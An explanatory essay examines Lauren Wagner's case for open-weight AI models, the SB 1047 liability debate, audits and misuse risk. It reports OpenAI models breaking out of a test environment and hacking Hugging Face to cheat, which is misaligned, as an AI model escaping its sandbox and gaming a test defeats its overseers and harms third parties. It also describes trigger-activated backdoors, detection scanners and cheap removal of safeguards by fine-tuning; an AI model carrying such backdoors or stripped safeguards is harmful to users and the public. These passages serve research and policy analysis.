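# Lauren Wagner's defense of open-weight AI models

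## Lauren Wagner and the dispute over publishing model weights

Lauren Wagner is a technology investor and AI policy adviser who favors publishing the weights of AI models, the numbers a model learns in training, so that anyone can download them and run the model. In February 2025, on a Just Security podcast about the Chinese company DeepSeek, she called herself "definitely an open source maximalist" and said she had "tangible reasons" for it, drawn largely from her work with big companies that were choosing AI systems. She held that "the affordances of open source outweigh the risks of releasing model weights", but she limited this to "this point in time" and said it was important to keep track of what newer models would let people do.

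So her maximalism was in effect provisional, though in the interview she named no capability that would change her position. Models have improved considerably since then. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute estimated that the cyber capabilities of the leading downloadable models were only four to seven months behind those of the best closed ones. Someone who agreed with Wagner's statement in early 2025 could reasonably disagree with it now.

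Wagner's public record on the subject consists of that one long interview, a letter she signed, some short posts and a few press quotations. Other people made many of the best-known arguments for open models, so she deserves neither credit nor blame for them.

### Her career and her interests

Wagner came to AI policy through product work. She led product marketing for Google Assistant at Google. She later led product strategy at Meta for transparency tools and for work on the integrity of information across Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. The exact years are unclear. The International Center for Law & Economics profile *Lauren Wagner* gives the order of these jobs without dates, but both had ended by September 2024, when the Carnegie Endowment's *The Future of AI Regulation* listed them as past work. Neither description connects her with Llama, Meta's family of downloadable models.

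After Meta, Wagner moved into investing and advising. She backed early-stage AI startups at Link Ventures, a job that had ended by August 2026. She also founded Radium, a studio that aims to speed up the adoption of trustworthy AI, and was using the Radium name by September 2024. At some point after leaving Meta, she became a senior adviser to Responsible Innovation Labs, where she launched an AI governance framework for more than 100 startups and venture capitalists, according to the undated Tech Policy Press profile *Lauren Wagner*.

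By September 2024 Wagner was advising the Data & Trust Alliance, a consortium of large companies. By February 2025 she was with ARC Prize, which runs benchmarks of AI reasoning, and by August 2026 she was its head of policy and growth. By July 2025 she was a nonresident fellow at the Abundance Institute, a think tank. By August 2026 she was also directing the AI-Enabled Policymaking Project, a lab she co-founded. The Foresight Institute's profile *Lauren Wagner* describes part of her focus as "reducing regulatory barriers" to new technology.

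Several of these ties give her a stake in the outcome. Her former employer Meta publishes open models. Just Security's profile *Lauren Wagner* notes that she invests her own money in young AI companies, some of them in regulated industries. As of August 2026, she was also a scout for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, helping it find startups to back.

Andreessen Horowitz campaigns on this question. In *The Little Tech Agenda for AI*, Perault and McCune (2025), the firm's heads of AI policy and government affairs, argued that AI rules should target harmful use and leave model development alone, and they discussed how to "keep open source open". The firm also signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter dated July 24, as did Meta and Google. One argument in the letter is that startups can build on open models without training their own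 or paying top prices for every task. By that argument, open weights cut costs for the kind of company Wagner invests in.

The profile gives no start date for the scout role, so she may have taken it on after her public statements of 2024 and early 2025. But her professional circle already shared her position by then. In September 2024 she signed an open letter asking California's governor to veto SB 1047, a bill on the safety of very large AI models. The other signatories included a co-founder of ARC Prize, five people from the Abundance Institute, and three from Andreessen Horowitz or its crypto arm.

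Some opponents of open-weight models also have a financial interest in the dispute. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) cites an Axios source close to the Trump administration who said that leading AI labs or their allies lobby for a ban on such models every three to five months. But a company's position does not always match what it sells. OpenAI and Google both sell access to closed models, yet both signed the July 2026 letter. Wagner's interests matter most when outsiders cannot check her claims, such as her account of what corporate buyers have told her in private.

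### What a download gives you

A model's weights are the enormous set of numbers adjusted during training until the model's outputs are good. A computer uses these numbers to calculate the model's response to a prompt, so anyone who wants to deploy a model generally needs its weights, as *Open-Access AI* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2024) explains.

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and lets customers send in prompts through a website or an API (application programming interface), which lets other programs use the model. ChatGPT and Claude work this way. The developer of an open-weight model posts the weights as a file for anyone to download. Some of these files need specialized hardware, while others are small enough for a personal device.

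Running the model yourself keeps your data on your own systems and frees you from the developer's rules. Uren describes a case from July 2026 in which both mattered. During a cybersecurity test, OpenAI models broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, an American AI company, to cheat. Hugging Face tried to analyze the break-in with leading closed models, but this required sending them real attack commands, and their safety filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese firm Z.ai, on its own hardware. Hugging Face got through a log of more than 17,000 events in hours, instead of the days it would normally have expected, and no sensitive data left its systems.

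Having the file also lets you test the model as long and as hard as you like, on a version that stays the same until you change it. Corporate teams told Wagner they preferred open models for this reason.

You can also fine-tune the model, which means changing its weights by training it a little further on new examples. Nobel and colleagues imagine an engineer who trains a general model on Stephen Sondheim's lyrics until it writes like Sondheim. Closed developers sell fine-tuning too, but they decide what material customers may use, and customers have to store their data on the developer's servers.

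The same technique removes safeguards. A commercial chatbot typically has some safeguards in its weights, because the model is trained to refuse certain requests, and others in the service around the model, such as filters on inputs and outputs. Someone who downloads the weights gets only the first kind. Lennart Heim, a RAND researcher who appeared on the podcast with Wagner, said that most of DeepSeek's political censorship, for example, happened in the company's own deployment and not in the model. Further training can also undo the refusals in the weights. In 2024, Nobel and colleagues pointed to "badLlama", a version of Llama with all of its original safeguards removed, and put the cost of removing such guardrails at less than $200. Uren cites research from May 2026 in which removal was still quick and easy.

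A developer can't take back weights it has published. If people misuse a closed model, its developer can block their accounts, add a filter or withdraw the model, because every prompt passes through its servers. Published weights sit on other people's machines, and those people can pass on copies. The developer can delete the original and post a safer version, but nobody has to switch. *Beyond the Binary*, a February 2026 report on governing open-weight models, treats this as a basic fact about them, and supporters of open weights accept it too. The companies that signed the Microsoft letter conceded that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace. They dispute only that prohibition is the right response.

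This somewhat complicates Wagner's qualifier "at this point in time". If the risks come to outweigh the benefits, developers can withhold the next model, but the last one will remain available. Relying on a judgment that holds only for now therefore requires someone to notice the change before a release.

### Open-weight is not quite open-source

In the strict sense, open source means that anyone may use, study, change and share a work, for any purpose. The Open Source Initiative, a nonprofit, maintains the standard definition for software, and Nobel and colleagues checked the license of Llama 3.2 against it. The license does let people redistribute the model and versions they have built from it. It falls short in other ways:

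- A company with more than 700 million monthly users needs separate permission from Meta.
- Meta bans a list of uses, where the definition allows no discrimination by purpose.
- The terms change if someone builds the model into a product.
- Meta has not published the training data, so outsiders can adjust the model but can't rebuild it.

Meta could fix most of this by editing the license. The missing data is a bigger problem. Nobel and colleagues argue that an outside engineer could tune Llama 2 but could not have used it to build Llama 3, so they call such models "open-access". The license's bans on certain uses are also only legal terms, and they did not prevent the creation of BadLlama, which plausibly violates the license.

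Wagner, like much of the industry, uses "open source" for any model with downloadable weights. Her sentence about affordances and risks treats open source and open weights as the same thing. Heim, in the same conversation, asked people to distinguish them. Her maximalism is best read as a position on weights, since Wagner did not say whether developers should also publish their training data.

### What governments could restrict

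Officials and legislators have considered several kinds of limit on open releases.

- Duties and liability for developers: SB 1047 would have required the makers of the most advanced models to follow safety protocols and take "reasonable care" to avoid catastrophic harms. Slater (2026), in *Supporting Openness & Safety*, objects that rules of this sort often assume a single company that controls what happens to its product downstream.
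- Review or approval before release: the White House plan of August 2026 is voluntary and exempts open models, as Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*, reported. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, wants that exemption gone.
- Export controls on weights: Beijing was reportedly weighing these in July 2026. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open models, but only at the right chokepoints.
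- Bans on foreign models: in July 2026 US officials threatened Chinese AI companies with sanctions and with the Entity List, which restricts what American firms may supply to the companies on it. A ban on using Chinese models would go further, and Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, asks whether anyone could implement a ban on open-weight models at all.

Developer duties and prior review apply while the developer still holds the only copy of a model. A ban is much harder to enforce once the model has already been released, because it has to reach everyone who has the file. The argument was still going on when *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026) reported on an appeal by the Business Software Alliance on December 2, 2026.

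### Her statements on the subject

Some of Wagner's public appearances dealt with neighboring topics. On July 29, 2025, Frazier, Wagner and Freedman (2025), in *Scaling Laws*, discussed SB 813, a later California bill, and the idea of having independent organizations verify AI systems. In 2026 she gave a talk for the Foresight Institute called "How to Build Trustworthy AI". The published descriptions of these two events don't mention open models. The following do bear on the subject:

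- September 12, 2024: she was one of four speakers in the Carnegie Endowment's online debate on whether SB 1047 would do more good than harm. Two spoke for the bill and two against. The announcement did not label the sides, but she signed the veto letter the same month.
- September 2024: she signed that letter as "Advisor, Radium Ventures", the 27th of 228 names. It contains the claim that SB 1047 "would stifle open-source AI development", which is the group's wording and not a statement of her own.
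- February 2025: she gave the Just Security interview, her fullest statement on open models.
- December 2025: she published a short post bearing on Chinese and American open models.

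## Whether developer liability would stop open releases

SB 1047 is the only restriction Wagner is on record as opposing. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024, the legislature passed it at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. Opponents feared that developers would be held liable for whatever others did with downloaded weights, and so would stop publishing them. That fear was still reasonable for the largest open models when the bill passed. The bill no longer posed much direct risk to startups that build on those models, but they stood to lose if Meta or a similar company stopped releasing them.

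### Wagner's part in the campaign

In May 2024 Wagner posted a thread for a working group at Context Fund, an organization that published critiques of the bill. She granted the bill's good intent but objected to using the law on an unsolved research problem. Context Fund's *Impacts Analysis of California's SB 1047* lists the same objection first, calling the liability system "ill-adapted to the task".

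Wagner does not necessarily share the rest of Context Fund's list. The group thought the bill's key terms were so uncertain that regulators could abuse them. It disliked giving power to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, which it saw as an attractive target for regulatory capture. It complained that the bill ignored threats from less advanced models. It wanted the state to fund research on evaluating models, help the field develop its own standards, and pass narrow laws on near-term problems such as labeling AI-generated content.

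Wagner's other contributions to the debate were brief. Politico quoted her in a report on "Little Tech" lobbying, the campaign that investors ran in the name of startups. The veto letter she signed in September, *Please Veto Senate Bill 1047*, is a few sentences long and doesn't explain how the bill would hold back open-source development or investment. (Its page is dated September 2023, which must be an error for 2024, since the bill did not exist in 2023.) Other opponents made the argument in detail.

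### What the bill required

Wiener aimed the bill at catastrophes it called "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological or nuclear weapon, or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The final text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) required a developer to write a safety protocol before training, protect the model from theft and be able to shut it down. The developer also had to test the model before release, hire an outside auditor every year from 2026, and report safety incidents within 72 hours. It could not release the model if there was "an unreasonable risk" that the model or a derivative of it would cause or materially enable a critical harm.

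The state attorney general could sue violators. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty for a first offense could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training. If that computing power cost $100 million, the penalty could be up to $10 million. Violators could also owe damages, which could be far larger.

All this applied only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations (individual calculations) at a cost of more than $100 million. Someone who fine-tuned such a model counted as a developer only if they used at least 3×10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million.

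Wiener's first draft, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), was much broader. Some of the most quoted objections concern provisions he later removed. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, listed the last big round of changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*.

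| | First text, February 2024 | Final text, August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations, or similar performance | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million |
| Standard | Rule out hazardous capabilities, or adopt a protocol giving "reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable care" |
| False certification | Perjury | Existing law on false documents |
| Shutdown | All copies and derivatives in a person's custody, control or possession | Only models and derivatives the developer controls |
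| Fine-tuning by others | The result stays a derivative, however much training it gets | The fine-tuner becomes the developer above the thresholds |

The "similar performance" clause would have brought more models under the bill each year as algorithms improved and computing got cheaper. Wiener dropped the clause and added the $100 million floor, which regulators could not lower.

### From liability to withheld weights

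Put in order, the opponents' argument goes like this:

1. A developer can't control weights once it has released them.
2. The law may hold the developer responsible for what other people do with them.
3. A cautious developer will therefore keep its best weights private.
4. Startups and researchers who can't afford to train large models lose the most.
5. Large closed developers gain, because their customers have fewer alternatives.

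In July 2024, Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* made the best case for the first three steps. If Meta had to vouch for copies of Llama even after someone else had removed their refusals, its only safe option might be to withhold the weights. Lawyers at big companies tend to advise against a risk when one reading of a law carries millions of dollars in liability.

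The example of a startup that spends $50,000 fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model in Meta's July 2024 release, shows who would have carried the burden. The bill's February text made it hard to tell whether this model was covered. Meta had used 3.8×10^25 operations to train it, well under the limit, but its performance was close enough to that of the leading closed models that it might have been covered anyway.

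If the bill did cover it, the main duties fell on Meta, not the startup. Meta could avoid most of them by certifying, under penalty of perjury, that it could reasonably rule out any hazardous capability, even after other people modified the model. Otherwise, Meta had to safeguard against harmful use of derivatives and set "reasonable requirements" for the people who made them, so the startup might have faced a stricter license.

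Under the final text, Llama 3.1 405B was outside the bill, and neither company had any duties. But suppose Meta then trained a successor with 2×10^26 operations for $200 million. The startup could fine-tune that model for $50,000 and still have no duties. At 2024 prices, when 10^26 operations cost roughly $100 million, it would have had to spend about $30 million on fine-tuning to count as a developer itself. The $10 million threshold would start to matter only once computing cost a third as much. Meta, however, would have had to decide before release whether other people's changes to the successor created an unreasonable risk. If Meta withheld the weights, the startup could not fine-tune the model.

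### How much the amendments answered

No one in this dispute denies that developers lose control of weights once they release them, but opponents complained that the bill required control anyway. The California Chamber of Commerce argued that developers would have to build a shutdown mechanism into their models, and that this was incompatible with releasing them openly. In June the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) proposed amendments that excluded derivatives outside the developer's control and let developers put the shutdown mechanism in the hardware. In its analysis, the committee assured open-source users that downloaded models would contain no "immutable kill switch". The final text kept that exclusion, so the objection no longer applied.

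Responsibility for other people's acts is a harder question. After the $100 million floor was added, Context Fund's *Analysis of the 7/3 Revision of SB 1047* still objected to criminal liability for developers who signed the required statement, and to a duty to prevent downstream modifications. The August amendments removed the perjury penalty and replaced "reasonable assurance", which sounds like a promise about results, with "reasonable care", which concerns the developer's conduct. Calvin explained that a developer would be liable only if its model had "materially enabled" the harm, and not if the attacker could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch.

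A company planning a large open release still had a lot to worry about. The bill's ban on releasing a model with unreasonable risks extended to derivatives. The bill also voided contracts that shifted liability to users in exchange for access, so Meta could not have used the Llama license to make the startup pay.

The definition of a derivative was also odd, because it counted a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, this excludes the cheap fine-tunes that remove a model's refusals, which are the ones people worry about. It looks like a drafting mistake, and it might have helped Meta in court. But an attorney general could have argued that the original model had materially enabled the harm. Meta's safety protocol also had to address modifications, explicitly including the removal of safeguards.

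It was also unclear what made a risk "unreasonable". Understanding AI compared models to trucks, which nobody proposes to ban even though a few people turn them into bombs. A model that helps someone attack a computer network may help many more people defend theirs. The final text listed four considerations for judging reasonable care, all concerning the developer's safety work. The list was not exhaustive, so a judge could have weighed a model's benefits too, but a company could not count on it.

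*California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk* also warned that a jury might find a precaution unreasonable years after the developer took it in good faith. Changing the standard to reasonable care did not remove this problem, although Calvin is right that reasonable care is the usual standard in existing liability law. One of the four considerations was how a developer's protocol compared with those of its peers. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who also signed the veto letter, predicted that companies would protect themselves by copying each other and that safety practice would stop improving.

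Wagner's objection held up better than most of these. The committee's staff, who supported the bill, came close to conceding it. Under the June version, the original developer stayed responsible for a fine-tuned model until someone else had used nearly a third as much computing power as the original training threshold. "It is not clear that this is possible," the staff wrote. They cited a leaked and possibly unreliable figure of 13 trillion tokens (small pieces of text) for the training of GPT-4, and OpenAI's statement that a model's behavior begins to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens. The second figure is about one 65-millionth of the first. A developer would therefore have been responsible for its model even after others had fine-tuned it far more than is needed to change its behavior.

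SB 1047's move to a reasonable care standard partly answers this objection, because the bill no longer required a guarantee. The law often requires people to be careful about things nobody fully understands. But a developer still has to know what careful people do, and there was no established way to make an open-weight model's refusals survive fine-tuning. Perhaps a careful developer would sometimes not release the model. Some of the bill's supporters accepted this. Zvi Mowshowitz, a newsletter writer, told Understanding AI that if SB 1047 stopped a release, that was a sign someone should have stopped it. Whether he was right depends on how much danger a release adds.

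### Who would have withheld, and who would have gained

The usual reply to the prediction that developers would withhold their weights is that the bill covered hardly anyone. In June 2024 the committee put the threshold at roughly ten times the computing power used to train any existing model. But about a month later Meta released a model that had used 38% of the threshold amount, and its next generation could easily have crossed it. Still, very few companies publish weights at that scale, so the prediction was mostly about Meta. The case for it is plausible, but it rests on how corporate lawyers tend to behave, not on evidence of what Meta would have decided.

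Other forecasts were weaker. Encina Advisors' *Economic Impacts of 2024 Bills* (2024), which appeared on a website of the Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, concluded that substantial parts of California's AI industry would close or leave the state. The firm admitted that the loss was hard to quantify. It published the report on August 12, three days before amendments addressed some of the uncertainty it was worried about.

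According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), Wiener defended the bill partly by pointing to its $10 million threshold, which spared nearly everyone who adapts an open model. The threshold answers the fear that startups would face duties of their own, but it does not help a startup whose supplier stops releasing open models. Yuriy Dybskiy, the founder of a small company called Puma.tech, told the governor that open models were the only way his company could compete with large companies. Understanding AI suggested that the market might split, with the best models closed and only much weaker ones open. Startups would then have had to rent the best models from the companies they hoped to compete with.

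Closed developers faced the same formal duties as Meta but could meet them more easily, since they can filter requests and block accounts. So the bill probably favored them somewhat. It is less clear that they wanted this advantage. OpenAI argued that the bill's national-security concerns belonged with the federal government, which you would not expect from a company that the law protected from competition.

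The competition argument was also a lobbying message. Axios' *Startups and VCs step up their DC game* (2024) reported that the startup accelerator Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz were visiting lawmakers more often in May 2024. Y Combinator wanted AI policy that promoted open source. In *Why YC went to DC*, its chief executive, Tan (2024), presented himself as "the voice of little tech". Karpf (2024), in *The “Little Tech Agenda” is Just Self-Serving Nonsense*, noted that Andreessen Horowitz had put nearly $50 million into political action committees, most of it into one that serves the crypto industry.

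Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face, which have long worked on open software or open models, sent Wiener their own letter of concern in August 2024. The worry therefore extended beyond investors, whose claims about the needs of small companies are fair to discount.

The campaign continued after the bill died. Axios' *Little tech launches new policy coalition* (2025) reports that Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator and several AI companies launched a coalition called the American Innovators Network in April 2025. At a roundtable the coalition sponsored in June 2026, guests warned that flawed rules could let the largest companies take over the industry, according to Axios' *Startups fear new AI rules will entrench big tech* (2026). By then they were objecting to the mix of different state laws.

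### The veto and SB 53

When Newsom vetoed the bill, he agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, according to the part of his message quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. But he wanted rules based on an empirical study of where AI systems were heading. That request is closer to Wagner's complaint about unsolved research than to the veto letter's claim about open source. Some critics thought the bill had already become too weak, including Eleveld and Jaisimha (2024), who wrote in *California SB 1047* that the technology lobby had turned "a watchdog into a lapdog".

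After the veto, Newsom set up a working group on frontier models, and Senator Scott Wiener returned in 2025 with SB 53. The state Senate passed it 37–0 (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025), and Newsom signed it that September. Wiener's office said it wrote into law the safety commitments that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already made voluntarily. The law mainly requires large developers to disclose how they manage catastrophic risks. It has no equivalent of SB 1047's ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk, the provision most likely to keep weights private.

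For that reason, releases since 2025 can't settle the argument about SB 1047. Developers have kept publishing strong models, but some of them are Chinese, and none has faced the liability that opponents feared. A fall in American releases would also be hard to interpret. Understanding AI warned in 2024 that training might become so expensive that not even Mark Zuckerberg could afford to give the weights away, regardless of California law.

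## Whether open weights make AI safer or easier to misuse

On the Just Security podcast in February 2025, Wagner said that buyers can test an open model's safety for themselves. This is right, though testing can't rule out a deliberate backdoor. She also said that open weights let more people work on protections, which is truer of defending other software than of fixing the models themselves. Her third claim was that the benefits of releasing weights outweighed the risk of misuse at the time. This claim has held up least well, because open models have become much better at hacking since then.

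### Testing a model instead of trusting its seller

Wagner had spent more than six months working with Fortune 100 companies that were deciding whether to buy AI systems or build their own. She described buying from a big lab as "kind of a black box". The lab shows a demo, and the customer has to trust that the product will work as shown, even though models change and their answers vary. Some of the companies' internal teams therefore preferred open models, which they could test in their own environment.

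Wagner's evidence comes from private conversations, and she didn't name the companies or say how many teams she meant. By her own account, companies were still buying from the big labs, partly because they thought they could sue a rich supplier if something went wrong. But she doesn't need a survey to support her basic point that a customer who has the weights can run tests that a customer with only an API can't.

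Lennart Heim doubted that those tests would find much. A model file is "just a bunch of numbers", he said on the same program, and someone could hide things in it. One danger is malware that runs when you load the file, and ordinary malware scanners are the first defense against it. The other is a backdoor in the weights. Heim described an experiment in which a model wrote good code until a particular trigger appeared, then wrote malicious code. You could build such a model into critical infrastructure and notice nothing until somebody said "the magic word". You would need to know what you were looking for to find the backdoor. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) points out that the trigger can be something as ordinary as the current year, so a backdoored model can pass standard safety tests.

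Detection has improved since the podcast. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that doesn't need to be given the trigger. Backdoored models tend to memorize the examples used to plant the backdoor, and the scanner gets them to output fragments of those examples, sometimes including the trigger. It then ranks suspicious phrases by how strongly they change the model's internal behavior and how predictable they make its output. An approximate version of the trigger often also activates the backdoor, which makes the search easier.

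In tests on backdoors that produce a fixed response, the scanner caught 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). With only 13 clean models, a scanner that wrongly flags one in five would still raise no false alarms about one time in 18. Heim's example, a model that writes malicious code, is harder to detect because the output varies. There, the scanner found a working trigger in most but not all of six models. An attacker could also train a model to ignore inputs that nearly match the trigger.

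Another limit is that Microsoft tested the scanner only on models with up to 14 billion parameters (individual weights), while Kimi K3, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has nearly 3 trillion. Microsoft warns against treating the scanner as a "silver bullet".

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a different method, which looks for the general area of a trigger. One test model dropped its safeguards when a request appeared between two lines from *Romeo and Juliet*. The method pointed to role-play as an archaic character, a useful lead, but the prompts it found did not set off the backdoor.

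Heim is still right that nobody can certify a large open model as clean. But Microsoft's scanner needs a model's files, so customers of a closed model can't use it. Heim acknowledged on the podcast that closed models were even harder to check. He said he thought a backdoor was less likely to have been planted by OpenAI or Anthropic than by the companies releasing open models. His trust in particular developers doesn't show that keeping weights private makes a model safer. An open model from a developer he trusted would presumably address both his worry and Wagner's.

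### Whether audits could replace release

Wagner has since co-authored a proposal for checking AI companies without publishing their weights. The January 2026 paper, led by Miles Brundage of the organization AVERI, has 48 authors. Each contributed to at least one section, but the paper states that authorship does not imply agreement with every claim.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent experts verify what frontier developers claim about safety and security. Auditors would interview staff and examine confidential material, including the model's internals, the training process and records of company decisions. They would publish their conclusions without revealing the confidential material.

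The proposal has four levels of assurance. It recommends the first, which matches the best current practice, for frontier AI in general. It calls for the leading developers to soon reach the second, which gives auditors more access and relies less on the company's own statements. At the fourth, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company, but the top two levels aren't feasible yet. The proposal also calls for governments to require audits when they buy AI, and for a separate body to hold the auditors to account.

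Auditing would solve much of the procurement problem Wagner described, since an auditor could check a seller's claims on behalf of thousands of customers. Auditors would also see how the company trained the model, which they couldn't learn from downloading it. Heim considered a transparent training process one of the few real protections against backdoors.

But a backdoor planted by the developer is a deliberate deception, so only the fourth level would reliably rule it out. Customers would have to trust the auditor, and an audit can go out of date within days or weeks if the developer changes its system. An audit also doesn't measure how well a model handles an insurance company's own claims files. The insurer has to test that itself, although it can do some of the testing through an API. Audits therefore weaken the argument that buyers need the weights to trust a model, but they don't give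 buyers the freedom to experiment that the weights do.

Audits would be useful for open developers too, because people can't learn from a model's weights what its developer tested or chose to ignore. Z.ai, for example, published no safety framework for its open model GLM-5.2, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

### More people working on protections

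Wagner also claimed that safety improves when more people build with a technology and look for ways to protect others from it. She said that at Google and Meta she had seen "the centralization, both of problem identification and solution proposals". She didn't want a handful of labs or academic institutions to control that work.

The backdoor research supports Wagner's argument. Microsoft developed its scanner on open models, and the work on the second method also used models that other people had published. If every developer had kept its weights private, outsiders could have done very little of this research.

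Open models are also useful for defending ordinary software, as in Hugging Face's investigation of its July break-in. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that in two outside evaluations GLM-5.2 performed about as well as leading US models at investigating security incidents and finding vulnerabilities. Moonshot argues that open weights let more organizations inspect their own software, including old systems that get little attention. But someone who finds a vulnerability can also exploit it. Whether defenders benefit more than attackers depends largely on whether they can fix the vulnerabilities they find before an attacker uses them.

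The claim resembles an old argument for open-source software, that the more people read the code, the more people might spot a bug. Anyone can find the faulty line in open-source code and suggest a correction, and the maintainers can send everyone an update. People can also find bad behavior in an open model, but they usually can't identify which weights cause it. Fixing the behavior may take further training or a filter around the model, and even then the developer can't patch every copy.

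People often neglect software updates too, so that last difference is easy to exaggerate. It matters more who keeps the old version. If a flaw makes a model unreliable or leaks its user's data, the user has a strong reason to install the fix. But if the flaw is that the model will help someone break into a network, an attacker will keep the old version. The software comparison is therefore reasonable for flaws that hurt the user but poor for misuse. To defend against misuse, defenders mostly have to protect the targets. They can do that well with open models, and their fixes also help people who have never downloaded one.

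Wagner's objection to letting a few labs decide which problems matter is harder to test, but it seems fair. Addressing it doesn't necessarily require releasing every frontier model's weights. Labs could give outside researchers access to closed models, and Brundage and colleagues recommend legal protection for good-faith safety research. But the labs would probably still choose who gets access.

### How much risk a release adds

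Wagner's third claim was that, "at this point in time", the benefits of releasing weights outweighed the risks of deliberate misuse. She mentioned nuclear risks, biological weapons and cyberattacks. Testing this claim requires knowing the marginal risk of a release, which is the chance of harm with the release minus the chance without it.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a cyberattack causing $10 billion in damage has a 2% chance of happening each year if a developer keeps its new model private. The chance isn't zero because attackers already have other models and tools. If the developer publishes the weights, the chance rises to 2.3%. The marginal risk is 0.3 percentage points, and the expected cost of the release is $30 million a year (0.003 × $10 billion). A critic who blamed the release for the whole 2.3% would exaggerate its effect almost eightfold. If the model helped defenders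 enough, the chance could fall below 2%, and the marginal risk would be negative.

The calculation can also hide risk that builds up over several releases. Suppose the yearly chance of the attack is 2%, and five developers publish models one after another, each adding 0.3 percentage points. Every developer can truthfully call its own contribution small, but the yearly chance has risen to 3.5%.

Mistakes are also more expensive with open weights. If there is a one-in-ten chance that the testers missed something and the release really adds 5 points, the expected cost is $50 million for every year the model remains dangerous (0.1 × 0.05 × $10 billion). A closed developer that noticed after a year could withdraw the model. If the weights were public and defenses took five years to catch up, the expected cost would be $250 million. This is why the objection that release is irreversible matters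 in practice. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes open release as "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*.

Wagner wanted people to track new capabilities, but she set no threshold at which a developer should stop publishing model weights. Open developers need such a threshold before they release a model.

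### Biological and cyber evidence

The evidence on biological misuse is worrying but indirect. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models outperform PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions, writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting lab work. Open models are only months behind, so people may soon be able to download models that give similar help, unless developers remove that ability. In July 2026, *CTC Sentinel*, a terrorism journal published at West Point, advised readers to assume that all frontier models will eventually be able to give terrorists meaningful help unless guardrails prevent it.

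That is a planning assumption rather than a measurement. An attacker would still need materials, equipment and practical skill, and we can't infer from expert-level answers how many attackers would succeed. But if the assumption is right, the risk is greater for open models than for closed ones, because users can remove an open model's guardrails.

Closed models aren't secure either. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that sophisticated attackers could get past safeguards about half the time with ten attempts. That figure comes from a discussion of prompt injection, in which attackers plant instructions in material that a model reads, so the rate for requests about weapons may differ. Still, any estimate of the chance of harm without an open-weight release has to include misuse of closed models.

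In July 2026, AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), measured cyber capabilities more directly by testing Kimi K3 on a simulated attack on a corporate network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average and finished once in ten attempts, while the strongest US models averaged 28.5 steps. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attack. The network had no active defenders, so the result suggests that Kimi K3 could attack a small, weakly protected business if someone gave it initial access.

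For a criminal who can't get around the safeguards on US models, Kimi K3 was a real improvement over GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open model, which reached step 11. Better US models already existed, but the testers had switched off those models' safeguards to measure their full ability, and members of the public can't do that.

There is less evidence about actual attacks. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* says that underground marketplaces sell ready-made AI tools that lower the skill an attacker needs, but this doesn't show how much of the harm comes from open weights. IISD's *Expert report identifies AI risks, recommends solutions* notes that the same international report found misuse of open-weight models harder to trace. A shortage of documented cases is therefore only weak evidence that misuse is rare.

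### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 Moonshot tried to reduce the danger before publishing a model. It removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro while trying to preserve general coding skills. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws:

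| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removals | 90.5% |

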